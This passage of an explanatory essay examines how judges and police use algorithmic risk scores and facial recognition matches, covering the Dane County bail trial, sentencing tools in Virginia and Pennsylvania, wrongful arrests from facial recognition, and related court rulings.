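This objection applies better to a rule that converts scores into sentences than to the scores themselves. A judge can use a forecast only to learn how often police rearrest people like the defendant, and still decide for herself what the law means, how serious the offense was and how much the risk should matter. The federal sentencing guidelines, with their grid of 258 boxes, are far more mechanical. Pruss replies that the guidelines apply only to sentencing, whereas debates about formalism concern how courts decide guilt. She thinks risk tools blur this boundary by bringing future findings of guilt into a present sentence. But a forecast of rearrest doesn't find anyone guilty, and she concedes that judges considered the risk of reoffending before these tools existed.

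Her point about the purpose of punishment is more persuasive. It makes sense to lengthen a sentence because of a man's age or education only if the purpose is to prevent crime, not to give him what he deserves. These purposes can conflict sharply. Many people would blame a man of 21 less than a man of 40 for the same crime, yet the younger man's age raises his risk score. A judge could limit the conflict by first deciding the most severe sentence that the offense deserves, then using the forecast only to decide whether to impose a milder one, such as probation.

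### When a score is used to help

Courts can also use scores to decide whom to offer drug treatment, supportive housing, a program instead of prison, or a reminder of a court date. Mistakes usually matter less here than in detention decisions. Reminding someone who would have come to court anyway wastes very little, while needless detention takes away a person's liberty and perhaps their job. Suppose an unnecessary reminder is one-hundredth as bad as a missed court date that it could have prevented. By the same reasoning as for detention cutoffs, the court should send a reminder to anyone with more than about a 1 percent chance of missing court.

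Enoch and colleagues suggest that some uses of statistics to allocate resources may not even seem suspicious. *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security* offers a reason why trials differ. A state that tries people risks harming them wrongfully, so it must guard against this, and relying on bare statistics leaves them insecure. An offer of treatment that a person is free to refuse doesn't threaten them in this way.

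A court should therefore need stronger justification to impose a burden than to offer help. To offer a service, it needs evidence that the tool is better than the available alternatives at identifying people who would benefit. To detain someone longer, it should also meet Jorgensen's conditions, and the court's confidence should be what she calls resilient, meaning that new information would be unlikely to overturn it. The more serious the harm, the more resilient that confidence has to be. A high score does little to make it resilient if nobody has asked whether the man has found work or recently had a stroke.

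A decision can include both help and burdens. Level 3 release in Tuolumne County, for example, includes court reminders but also check-ins that take up a person's time. Treatment also becomes a burden if a judge can jail someone for missing a session. And where a program has few places, a score that gets one person out of prison may keep another in.

A court might try to avoid these problems by using only low scores, and only to release people or shorten their sentences. Jorgensen objects that the benefits would go mainly to people without the disadvantages that raise a score. She thinks this partial reform may be worse than none, because those left behind would have little political power and the majority could then ignore them. That is a speculative reason to keep low-risk people in jail. A more immediate danger is that judges would become harsher toward everyone else. Hiding the high scores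 wouldn't entirely prevent this, because a judge who receives no score can infer that it wasn't low.

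## What do judges do with algorithmic advice?

Before a county decides which risk scores its judges should see, it needs to know whether the scores will affect their decisions. The best evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab gave judges a risk score in randomly chosen cases. They believe theirs was the first randomized trial of a risk score in real hearings.

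### The Dane County trial

People who are still in jail after an arrest in Dane County soon appear before a commissioner, a judicial officer who decides on bail. The main choice is between a signature bond, which requires a promise to return but no money, and cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, in which a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The commissioner received a printout only in even-numbered cases. It gave the scores, a recommendation on bail, and the age and criminal history they were based on. In every case the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added facts about the person's record, job or family.

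The trial ran from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 cases from its first year. The commissioner ordered exactly 705 signature bonds in the group with the printout and 705 in the slightly smaller group without it, which might suggest that the printouts made no difference. But the same counts look different when we separate them by what the PSA recommended:

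| Cases in which the commissioner ordered cash bail | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The printout moved decisions toward the recommendation in both directions, and the two changes almost canceled out.

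The commissioner's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30 percent of cases without the printout and 24.5 percent with it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the PSA followed it 70 percent of the time, but 70 percent is how often the commissioner agreed with the recommendation without seeing it. To measure the printout's influence, we have to compare the two groups, which differ by only 5.6 percentage points.

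Although the trial covered many cases, one commissioner handled "the vast majority" of first appearances, according to *Judging from Empirical Research* (2017), an article in the Harvard Law School magazine The Practice. The Associated Press (2019) reported on a hearing before Commissioner Brian Asmus in which the defendant had three pending misdemeanor cases and had missed a court date. Asmus called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, saying that he would go along with the PSA. Scores may matter most in close cases, but a trial dominated by one official can't show how much judges differ in using them. That official may also have learned to think in the PSA's terms even without a printout, in which case the trial would underestimate the PSA's effect.

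### Did the advice improve decisions?

Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as a correct decision if the person would have missed court or been arrested again on a signature bond, and as a mistake otherwise. Nobody can observe what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond, but randomization makes it possible to compare the number of mistakes with and without the printout. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom the same unknown number, *N*, would behave well on a signature bond. Without the printout, the commissioner gives signature bonds to 560 people who then behave well, so the other *N* − 560 receive cash bail needlessly. With the printout, 580 people behave well on signature bonds, so *N* − 580 receive cash bail needlessly. Whatever *N* is, the printout has prevented 20 needless orders of cash bail.

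In the real data, the printout did not significantly change the rate of mistakes, whether Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. They call this analysis an illustration of their method because the data were incomplete. The trial's final report used the full 30 months of cases and a two-year follow-up. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the results. New criminal activity occurred before the case ended in 28 percent of cases with the printout and 27 percent of those without it. The printout also made no significant difference to missed court dates, days in jail before trial or measures of racial fairness.

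The advice changed decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new criminal activity, the share who received signature bonds fell from 58 to 45 percent, and the share who received cash bail of $500 or less rose from 19 to 30 percent.

Danser and colleagues offer two best guesses about why these changes had no visible benefit. The first is that the PSA did not separate higher-risk from lower-risk people well in Dane County, where people with quite different scores missed court at similar rates. The second is that bail rarely changed what people did. They estimate that only about 5 percent of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on, for example, low cash bail. A weak score would explain both why arrests did not fall and why the commissioner's decisions were no more accurate. The second reason could explain only the arrests, because Ben-Michael and colleagues count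 cash bail as correct even if it prevents nothing.

The printout may have made decisions more consistent. In their interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) found that the type and amount of bail varied less when judges had the printout, and that this effect was strong. Consistency is valuable if it means that similar people are treated similarly, but less so if the score that makes them look similar predicts little.

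The same printout had more influence outside the courtroom. Commissioners could specify how closely pretrial staff should supervise a released person, but they rarely did. Greiner and colleagues report that when commissioners left the level open in cases with a printout, staff applied the level it recommended. The PSA, though only advisory for bail, therefore usually determined supervision. A study of commissioners' decisions alone would not have detected this effect.

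### Following the recommendation every time

The PSA recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while the commissioner ordered it in about 25 percent. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that always following the PSA's recommendations would have led to substantially more needless cash bail, especially for nonwhite arrestees, without clearly reducing mistaken releases. This is partly because of the grid the county uses to turn scores into recommendations. A more lenient grid would have led to fewer needless orders of cash bail from the same scores.

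Whether the commissioner's decisions were better overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the evidence favors the commissioner if a needless order of cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken signature bond. For new violent arrests, it favors the commissioner even if the needless order is only 0.35 times as bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the evidence clearly favored the PSA.

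They also estimated when giving the commissioner the printout would help, using new arrests as the outcome. The best policy they found was to provide it only when both scores were fairly high and the PSA had flagged a risk of violence. Even that would have reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never providing it.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia uses a risk tool at sentencing to identify drug and property offenders who might safely avoid prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that after the state introduced the tool, defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac report no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration. As in Dane County, the scores changed some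 people's treatment without improving the overall results.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, age, marital status and employment all predicted when judges would be more lenient than the recommendations. Judges' treatment of young defendants is the easiest to explain, because youth raises a risk score but can also reduce blame. *Breaking open the “black box”* (Sawyer 2018) describes research by Stevenson and Slobogin in which age accounted for roughly 60 percent of the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than the tool suggests may agree with its prediction and still think the defendant deserves less punishment.

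This explanation doesn't work for race, which was also associated with departures. Pruss (2023) notes in *Ghosting the Machine* that Virginia judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. Some of that difference could reflect case facts that researchers couldn't see, but bias among judges could also explain it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a tentative simulation by Stevenson and Doleac, in which always following the tool's recommendations would have shortened sentences, lowered incarceration and slightly increased reoffending. Pruss adds that doing so would have lengthened sentences for young people. The judges' discretion therefore prevented some of the benefits the legislature wanted as well as some of the harm.

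The tool's influence in Virginia weakened over time. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) describes an earlier study by Stevenson that found a similar decline in Kentucky. Judges' use of risk assessments there rose sharply and then, as official support faded, fell just as sharply. A study that covers only the first months after a court adopts a tool may therefore exaggerate the tool's lasting effect.

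### Judges who override well

Average results can also hide differences in skill among judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges who had an algorithm's recommendations when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Because the court assigned cases at random, the researchers could compare the results of different judges' overrides. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that some judges did better than the algorithm.

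To find out why, the researchers collected facts from the case reports that were missing from the original data, such as where defendants lived, whether there were aggravating circumstances, and what the pretrial officer recommended. They then trained a model to predict the judges' decisions. Adding these facts improved the model's predictions for the judges who beat the algorithm but worsened them for the others. This suggests that the better judges used the facts more systematically.

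The two groups also responded to different facts. The better judges were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances and a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. Relying on the address made these judges' decisions worse, even though it may look like a good reason to depart from a score. With only 62 judges, the evidence is no more than suggestive, but it fits the view that an override is justified only when the judge's extra information is strong enough.

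Judges may sometimes override the algorithm for reasons that have little to do with the defendant. Esthappan cites an earlier version of the same research, in which judges became more likely to impose harsher terms than the algorithm recommended after a prominent local event, such as when an unrelated defendant was released and then arrested for a violent crime. Judges learn almost nothing about the defendant before them from such an arrest, but it may remind them how much criticism a mistaken release can attract.

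### Earlier experiments and pooled studies

Laboratory studies had already suggested that advice would have limited effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another 2019 study, by Green and Chen, advice made people's predictions more accurate, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm. The advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effects on high-risk defendants differed by race. These experiments asked people only to predict, so they couldn't show how judges weigh a prediction against the other aims of a real decision.

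A review by Viljoen and colleagues, also from 2019, was more encouraging. They pooled 22 observational studies of risk tools and estimated odds ratios of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. If half of all defendants would otherwise go to jail, an odds ratio of 0.63 lowers that share to about 39 percent. If 30 percent would otherwise reoffend, an odds ratio of 0.85 lowers that share to about 27 percent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call both reductions small, though the drop in incarceration would be a large change for a jail. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so Viljoen and colleagues rated the strength of the evidence as low.

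Without a control group, researchers who compared jail time or missed court dates in Dane County before and after the PSA could have credited it with the effects of other reforms. In 2016, ten months before it introduced the PSA, the county changed its rules so that people would see a commissioner sooner after arrest. Greiner and colleagues cite a court estimate that this cut the median wait from 64.5 hours to 47.7. Just before the PSA trial began, the county also started offering text reminders of court dates.

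### Why judges set scores aside

Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania, along with probation officers and current and former staff of the state's sentencing commission, about a tool the state introduced in 2020. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and some called it "useless" or "a waste of time." The commission also found in its first analysis that the tool had no effect on sentencing.

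The tool adds up points for factors such as age, gender and prior convictions to produce a score from 0 to 18, but the judge never sees the score. The judge sees "Additional Information" if the defendant's risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is meant to prompt the judge to order a presentence report, which may help identify someone suitable for an alternative sentence. The judge can't tell from the message whether the defendant's risk is low or high.

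Pruss argues that the judges' behavior has three organizational causes. Counties had their own habits about when to order presentence reports. After years of criticism, the commission had removed the most controversial parts of the tool, including a display comparing a defendant's score with other people's. Judges also received poor information about the tool. She argues that distrust of algorithms does not explain their behavior, since even strong supporters of risk assessment criticized this tool. Only 15 of the 86 judges she approached agreed to an interview, and she thinks they were probably more familiar with risk tools than most. If so, the other judges may have used this one even less.

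Judges can also be unfamiliar with a tool that gives them more information. Sawyer cites a survey in which only 29 percent of Virginia judges said they were "very familiar" with the state's tool, while 22 percent were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar. Most of the judges thought the risk of reoffending should count in sentencing eligible offenders, but most also said their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison. In 2016, 58 percent of the eligible offenders whom the tool rated low risk did not receive an alternative sentence. A judge may accept that an offender is low risk and still send him to prison because the area has no suitable treatment program.

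In Dane County, judges who later reviewed bail could see the PSA printouts in half the cases, but few of them looked. Greiner and colleagues describe one who did, Judge Nicholas McNamara. He used the two numerical scores and the records behind them but paid little attention to the recommendation. He also gave little weight to the violence flag because he didn't know how the PSA calculated it. Discounting a warning he couldn't interpret was reasonable, though an explanation of the flag would have helped him decide whether to use it.

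The first hearings usually lasted three to seven minutes, and the commissioner saw about 20 to 40 people in an afternoon, which left little time to consider a score. If the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, the commissioner ordinarily ordered one, whatever the printout recommended.

### Scores as justifications

Judges can also use a score to defend a decision they would have made anyway. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023. He found that they cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. They had to process many cases with limited resources, protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and follow the law under public scrutiny. A high score could help a judge explain a harsh decision under these pressures.

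A judge who wants to detain a man accused of assault can cite his risk score if it is high and emphasize the charge if it is low. The score then affects her explanation but not her decision, so a transcript in which she cites it would overstate its influence. A judge's own account of the score's influence, which satisfied the court in *Loomis*, is no more reliable.

Esthappan's sample included 44 percent of the judges who handled pretrial hearings in those courts, a high share for this kind of research. Interviews can show that a practice exists, but not how often it changes a decision. The practice may also vary between courts. In Dane County, the printout made cash bail less common when it recommended a signature bond, so its effect there was not limited to justifying harsh decisions.

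Actual decisions in Kentucky provide evidence that judges use algorithmic advice selectively. Pruss describes research on a pretrial tool that the state had adopted to reform bail, which found that judges rejected the tool's lenient recommendations for Black defendants more often than for similar white defendants. Racial disparities in release grew, but the total number of releases did not rise, so the total alone would not have revealed the change.

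### Do judges rely on scores too much?

Many critics worry about automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice when other available information should have changed the decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest judges rely too much on risk tools. They point to frequent overrides, the null result in Dane County and the tool's declining influence in Virginia. This is good evidence that judges will not simply follow the score.

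Frequent overrides do not rule out automation bias in particular cases, because a judge who often overrides a tool may still follow it when it is wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the printout did not clearly help the commissioner reject the PSA's mistaken recommendations.

Surveys can also make judges seem more reliant on scores than they are. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 79 percent of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with a tool's recommendations. But the Dane County commissioner's decisions matched 70 percent of the recommendations when the commissioner hadn't seen them, so a judge who hardly uses the tool could truthfully say the same.

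A small average effect can hide the fact that some judges ignore a risk tool and others use it selectively. In an invented example, two judges each hear 100 similar cases, and each would detain 20 people without a tool. After the county adopts one, the first judge ignores it and still detains 20. The second uses high scores to justify six more detentions but never releases anyone because of a low score, so she detains 26. The average rises from 20 to 23, and an evaluator who looked only at that figure might report a modest effect on judges, missing that the second judge accounts for the whole increase.

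To find this out, the evaluator would have to separate the decisions by judge and by recommendation. Also comparing them by race could reveal a pattern like Kentucky's. This requires a large study, because each division makes the groups of cases smaller. In Dane County, for example, Imai and colleagues found some evidence that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for higher-risk men. But only about a fifth of the people in the trial were women, and the researchers called the evidence no more than suggestive.

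### A language model in the judge's place

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model on the Dane County cases. They told Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to act as a judge there and described the risks of unnecessary incarceration and of release. For each person, they gave it the 12 facts used for the PSA and asked it to choose between cash bail and release without it, and to explain its choice in detail.

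The model was harsher than the commissioner. Its choices would have led to substantially more needless cash bail in every group examined, generally without significantly reducing mistaken releases. Its overall rate of mistakes was also higher, even though it could write a detailed explanation.

The comparison was uneven, because the commissioner could read the police officer's account and listen to the lawyers, while the model received only the facts behind the PSA. The researchers also used a single prompt and a setting that always produced the same answer to it, so they couldn't tell whether different wording would have changed the model's advice. The result is a reason not to use that kind of model in this way, but it is weak evidence about what a newer model could do with a full case file.

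No one showed the commissioner the model's advice either, so we can't learn from the test how judges would respond to it. A court could find out by repeating the Dane County design and providing a model's recommendation only in even-numbered cases. The effect could well differ from the PSA's, because a judge can copy a model's reasons into a ruling. If judges already cite scores selectively to justify harsh decisions, ready-made reasons might make that easier.

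## When may investigators act on an algorithmic lead?

A judge usually receives a risk score at a hearing, where a lawyer can dispute it. When face recognition software gives a detective a name, the person named has no chance to reply. The detective may also have less time than a judge, for example if a suspect is about to leave the country. An arrest also requires only probable cause, roughly a fair probability that the person committed the crime, whereas a conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. American courts have refused to express probable cause as a percentage.

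A detective can often check a lead before acting on it, whereas nobody can check today whether a defendant will reoffend next year. If an algorithm matches a man to someone who was in a bank last August, his phone records or work schedule may show whether he was there. The detective therefore needs very little justification to look into the match and much more to arrest him. Looking into a wrong match wastes a few hours, while an arrest may put an innocent person in jail for months.

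### From a photograph to an arrest

A face recognition search normally leads to an arrest in six steps:

1. **Probe image:** investigators choose a picture of the unknown person, often a still from a security camera.
2. **Comparison:** the software turns the face into a set of numbers, called a template, and compares it with the templates of photographs in a gallery, such as a collection of mug shots.
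3. **Candidates:** the software lists the most similar faces in order, often with similarity scores.
4. **Human review:** an examiner or detective decides whether any candidate looks like the person in the probe image.
5. **Further inquiry:** detectives look for other evidence that connects the candidate with the crime.
6. **Arrest:** if they think they have probable cause, they usually ask a judge for a warrant.

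In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a store, which he had not done. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that a trained state examiner had picked him from hundreds of photos returned by facial recognition software. She later described in detail how his lips, cheeks and facial hair matched the thief's. Her comparison may have been careful, but the software had searched for similar faces, and people are poor at telling similar unfamiliar faces apart.

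Other searches went wrong earlier in the process. In the St. Louis area, detectives investigating an attack on a security guard searched with a blurry image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask, although the system's manual specifies high-quality images. The search produced the name of Christopher Gatlin, who spent 16 months in jail before prosecutors dropped the case. Even with a good image, every candidate is wrong if the culprit's photo is not in the gallery.

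Similarity scores are easy to misread because they measure how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) reports that a search rated Robert Dillon a 93 percent match for a man who had tried to lure a child from a restaurant. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* cites a former casino guard's sworn statement that he received up to a dozen false alerts a day with similarity scores of 100 percent. The casino's security director estimated that around 10 percent of alerts were false, while the guard estimated closer to 50 percent.

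A correct match can also lead to the wrong arrest. Miami police correctly identified Jason Vernau as the man in a bank's video, but a bank investigator had sent them the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate check. Police need evidence that connects the person to the crime as well as evidence that the match is correct.

### How likely is a match to be correct?

Suppose police search a gallery of 10 million photos, each of a different person, with software that makes one false match per million comparisons. They should expect about 10 false matches. If the software also matches the culprit, there are about 11 matches, and without other evidence each has about a 9 percent chance of being correct.

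The result depends heavily on the size of the gallery and on how often it includes the culprit. With the same false match rate, the share of correct matches over many searches would be:

| Photos in gallery | False matches per search | Software always matches the culprit | Culprit is missing from half of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 0.25 | 80% | 67% |
| 10 million | 10 | 9% | 5% |

A larger gallery is more likely to include the culprit, but it includes more people who look like him. The false match rate of one in a million is only an illustration. The Post reports that face recognition is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos, but that nobody has independently tested it on the poor images police often use. In federal tests in 2019, some software misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men. If the false match rate were 100 times higher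 across the smaller gallery, a search would produce about 25 false matches, and even if it always matched the culprit, only about 4 percent of matches would be correct.

In a real search, some candidates are more likely than others to be the culprit, since he will probably rank near the top if his photo is in the gallery. But investigators can give the ranking too much weight. The Post cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to make false matches with prints at the top of a computer's list.

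A single independent fact can greatly change the chance that a match is correct. Suppose the culprit certainly lives near the store, but only one in 20 falsely matched people does. A candidate who lives nearby then has a 67 percent chance of being the culprit, up from 9 percent, and police can rule out candidates who live farther away. In Dillon's case, an employee said the suspect was a regular at the restaurant, but Dillon lived 300 miles away. A search of license plate readers also found no sign of his car in the area around the time of the crime. Police should have treated both facts as strong evidence against the match.

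### Why a photo line-up doesn't confirm a match

After a search, police often put the candidate's photo in a line-up with photos of several other people and ask a witness to choose. A restaurant employee picked Dillon's photo from such a line-up, and police used the choice to get a warrant. The psychologist Gary Wells told the Post that this kind of line-up can effectively trick a witness, because the software may have found someone who looks so much like the culprit that many people couldn't tell them apart.

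The witness's choice may add little, as an invented example shows. Suppose that witnesses pick the culprit 70 percent of the time when shown him, and pick a close lookalike 60 percent of the time when shown the lookalike instead. If the candidate had a 9 percent chance of being the culprit before the line-up, being picked raises it only to about 10 percent. Now suppose police had found him through a tip about his car. If he were innocent, he would look like the culprit only by coincidence, so witnesses might pick him 15 percent of the time. Being picked would then raise a 9 percent chance to about 32 percent.

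A detective's own comparison of the photos has the same weakness. Independent corroboration is evidence, such as a fingerprint at the scene, that would be much less likely if the candidate were only a lookalike. Such evidence can also clear a candidate. In Woodbridge, New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene clearly pointed to another person.

Police can make a weak line-up worse by steering the witness. The guard in Gatlin's case had a brain injury and said he remembered very little. He first put Gatlin's photo in the discard pile and pointed to another man. A detective then encouraged him to imagine the two men in stocking caps. The guard picked Gatlin, and the detective accepted his choice. The judge later watched the video and excluded the identification.

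In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology*, Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed tainted line-ups. They work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents several of the people arrested, but Wells's explanation doesn't depend on their count.

### What police departments do

The Post identified 75 police departments that use face recognition and obtained arrest records from 40 of them. Records from 17 departments were too vague to show whether officers had corroborated their matches. Of the other 23 departments, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. The Post counted departments where this had happened, so its figures don't show what share of arrests lacked such evidence.

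Nobody knows how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest. The Post knew of eight people wrongfully arrested this way when it published its investigation, and Yu and Wessler later listed 14. These are minimum figures because police seldom disclose a search. Calculating an error rate would also require a count of all searches, which isn't available. Face recognition has also helped police solve difficult cases. Federal investigators used it after the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, but they also gathered phone location data and social media posts.

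Two neighboring police forces may have made different decisions about the same facial recognition match. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?* summarizes a lawsuit by Angela Lipps, whom the match linked to bank thefts in North Dakota in 2025. According to the suit, West Fargo police declined to seek charges because the match was uncorroborated, but a Fargo detective obtained a warrant. Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away, spent nearly six months in jail. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that Fargo denies relying on the match alone but admits it had no written policy on face recognition and gave no in-house training.

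Detroit now has stricter rules. In June 2024, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported, the city agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change its practices. ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* lists the main terms:

- Police may not arrest someone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.
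- They may not hold a line-up on the basis of a match without independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including higher error rates for people of color.
- An audit must cover every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The second rule is the most useful because it requires independent evidence before a witness sees the photo. A rule that only forbade arrests based on a match would let police use a line-up as the additional evidence. A court can enforce the agreement for four years. Yu and Wessler report that Indiana has put a similar protection into state law.

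### What the courts have decided

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky addressed uncorroborated face recognition matches. The case began in August 2024, when a man tried to cash a suspicious check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's video through face recognition. The search returned a mug shot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile in someone else's name. Kilmer decided that both showed the culprit. Police arrested Osorio in January 2025, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska.

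Osorio sued, and Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and Meredith took Osorio's account as true for this ruling, so the facts may turn out differently.

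The warrant application said only that Kilmer had found the mug shot with investigative tools and that the two men matched. It didn't mention face recognition, so the judge who signed the warrant had no reason to ask about false matches or corroboration. Meredith thought there was good reason to believe that the judge would have refused the warrant if given a full account. In Sparrow and Flenady's terms, Kilmer had vouched for the match without giving anyone the information they needed to question it.

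A federal court in Detroit reached a different result in 2025. Police had arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition search matched her face and a robbery victim picked her photo. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that the judge found the arrest troubling but dismissed the suit because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The officer was not immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled her out. Since probable cause depends on what an officer knows at the time, this approach gives suspects little protection when an officer doesn't look for contrary evidence. It also lets a line-up strengthen a case even though the witness may have picked a lookalike.

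### Informants and detection dogs

Courts already have rules for other sources that police can't fully check. In *State v. Tolbert*, an Ohio murder case, the defense compared a face recognition match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which can't establish probable cause by itself. ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* reports that the judge agreed and suppressed the evidence police found using the resulting search warrant. Prosecutors appealed the ruling.

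In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the leading case on anonymous tips, police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received a letter saying that Sue Gates would drive to Florida and that her husband Lance would fly down and drive the car back full of drugs. Police confirmed that he flew to Florida and set off north by car the next morning. The US Supreme Court held that the letter and these details together gave probable cause for a search. It rejected a rule that police must separately establish how an informant knows something and why he is believable. Both questions still matter, but a judge should consider all the circumstances together, and strength on one point can make up for weakness on another.

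Under *Gates*, a detective should tell the judge how the software produced the name, how well it performs with images of similar quality, and what else connects the person to the crime. An unusually reliable system might need less corroboration. But some confirmed details are weak evidence. The letter writer in *Gates* predicted travel plans that a stranger would be unlikely to know, so confirming them suggested inside knowledge. If a search returns a name and address, confirming that the man lives there does not help show that he committed the crime.

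The comparison with informants is imperfect. An informant may lie out of spite, which facial recognition software cannot do, and researchers can test the software on thousands of known faces. But an informant may have seen the crime or heard the culprit talk about it, while a match is evidence only of how someone looks.

A trained dog is more like the software because people can test both. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a dog signaled that it smelled drugs at the door of a truck. Florida's highest court had required the state to produce records of how often the dog had been wrong in the field. The US Supreme Court disagreed, holding that success in a proper certification or training program can be enough reason to trust a dog's alert, provided that the defendant has a chance to challenge the evidence. Field records can mislead because a dog that alerts to a car with no drugs in it may have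 smelled drugs that were there earlier, whereas in a controlled test the trainers know where the drugs are.

Face recognition's excellent laboratory results may not satisfy this standard, because *Harris* also allows defendants to argue that the tests were too easy or that conditions in their own case made an alert unreliable. A test on clear passport photos is poor evidence that software can identify a hooded man in a dark video. To meet the standard, the software and the examiner should both have passed tests with images and galleries like those in the case. Defendants must also learn that police used face recognition, or they can't challenge it.

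The number of comparisons makes an even greater difference. Suppose a dog alerts to 90 percent of cars with drugs and 5 percent of cars without them, and sniffs 1,000 suspicious cars, 100 of which contain drugs. It alerts correctly to 90 cars and falsely to 45, so two-thirds of its alerts are correct. Its false alarm rate is 50,000 times the software's rate of one in a million, yet its alerts are far more likely to be correct than matches from a gallery of 10 million. Officers had some reason to suspect each car, while the software compared the probe image with millions of people nobody suspected.

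A false match can also do more harm than a false alert. Police who search a car after a false alert find nothing and usually let the driver go, but after a false match they may jail someone who then has to prove that he was somewhere else.

### Risk ratings and whom to protect

Algorithms can also help officials decide whom to protect. The EU bans some systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime, but Spanish police use a risk rating system called VioGén, introduced in 2007, to protect victims of domestic violence. Officers answer a standard set of questions about a case, and a formula rates the risk of further violence. The rating helps determine how much protection the victim gets. The most dangerous error is a rating that is too low, because police may then give the victim too little protection.

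Officers can raise a VioGén rating if they think the formula has missed something. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the automatic rating in about 95 percent of cases. As in Dane County, however, this agreement doesn't show how much officers defer to the tool. An evaluator would need to check how often officers raised the rating when they had strong evidence of danger that the formula didn't use.

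A fault in a child welfare tool let De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) study something similar. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examines calls reporting possible abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff who answer these calls decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 that a statistical model calculates from county records. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the system marks the call as a mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it.

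For some time, a technical fault caused database searches to return zeros instead of the correct information. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were much too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen.

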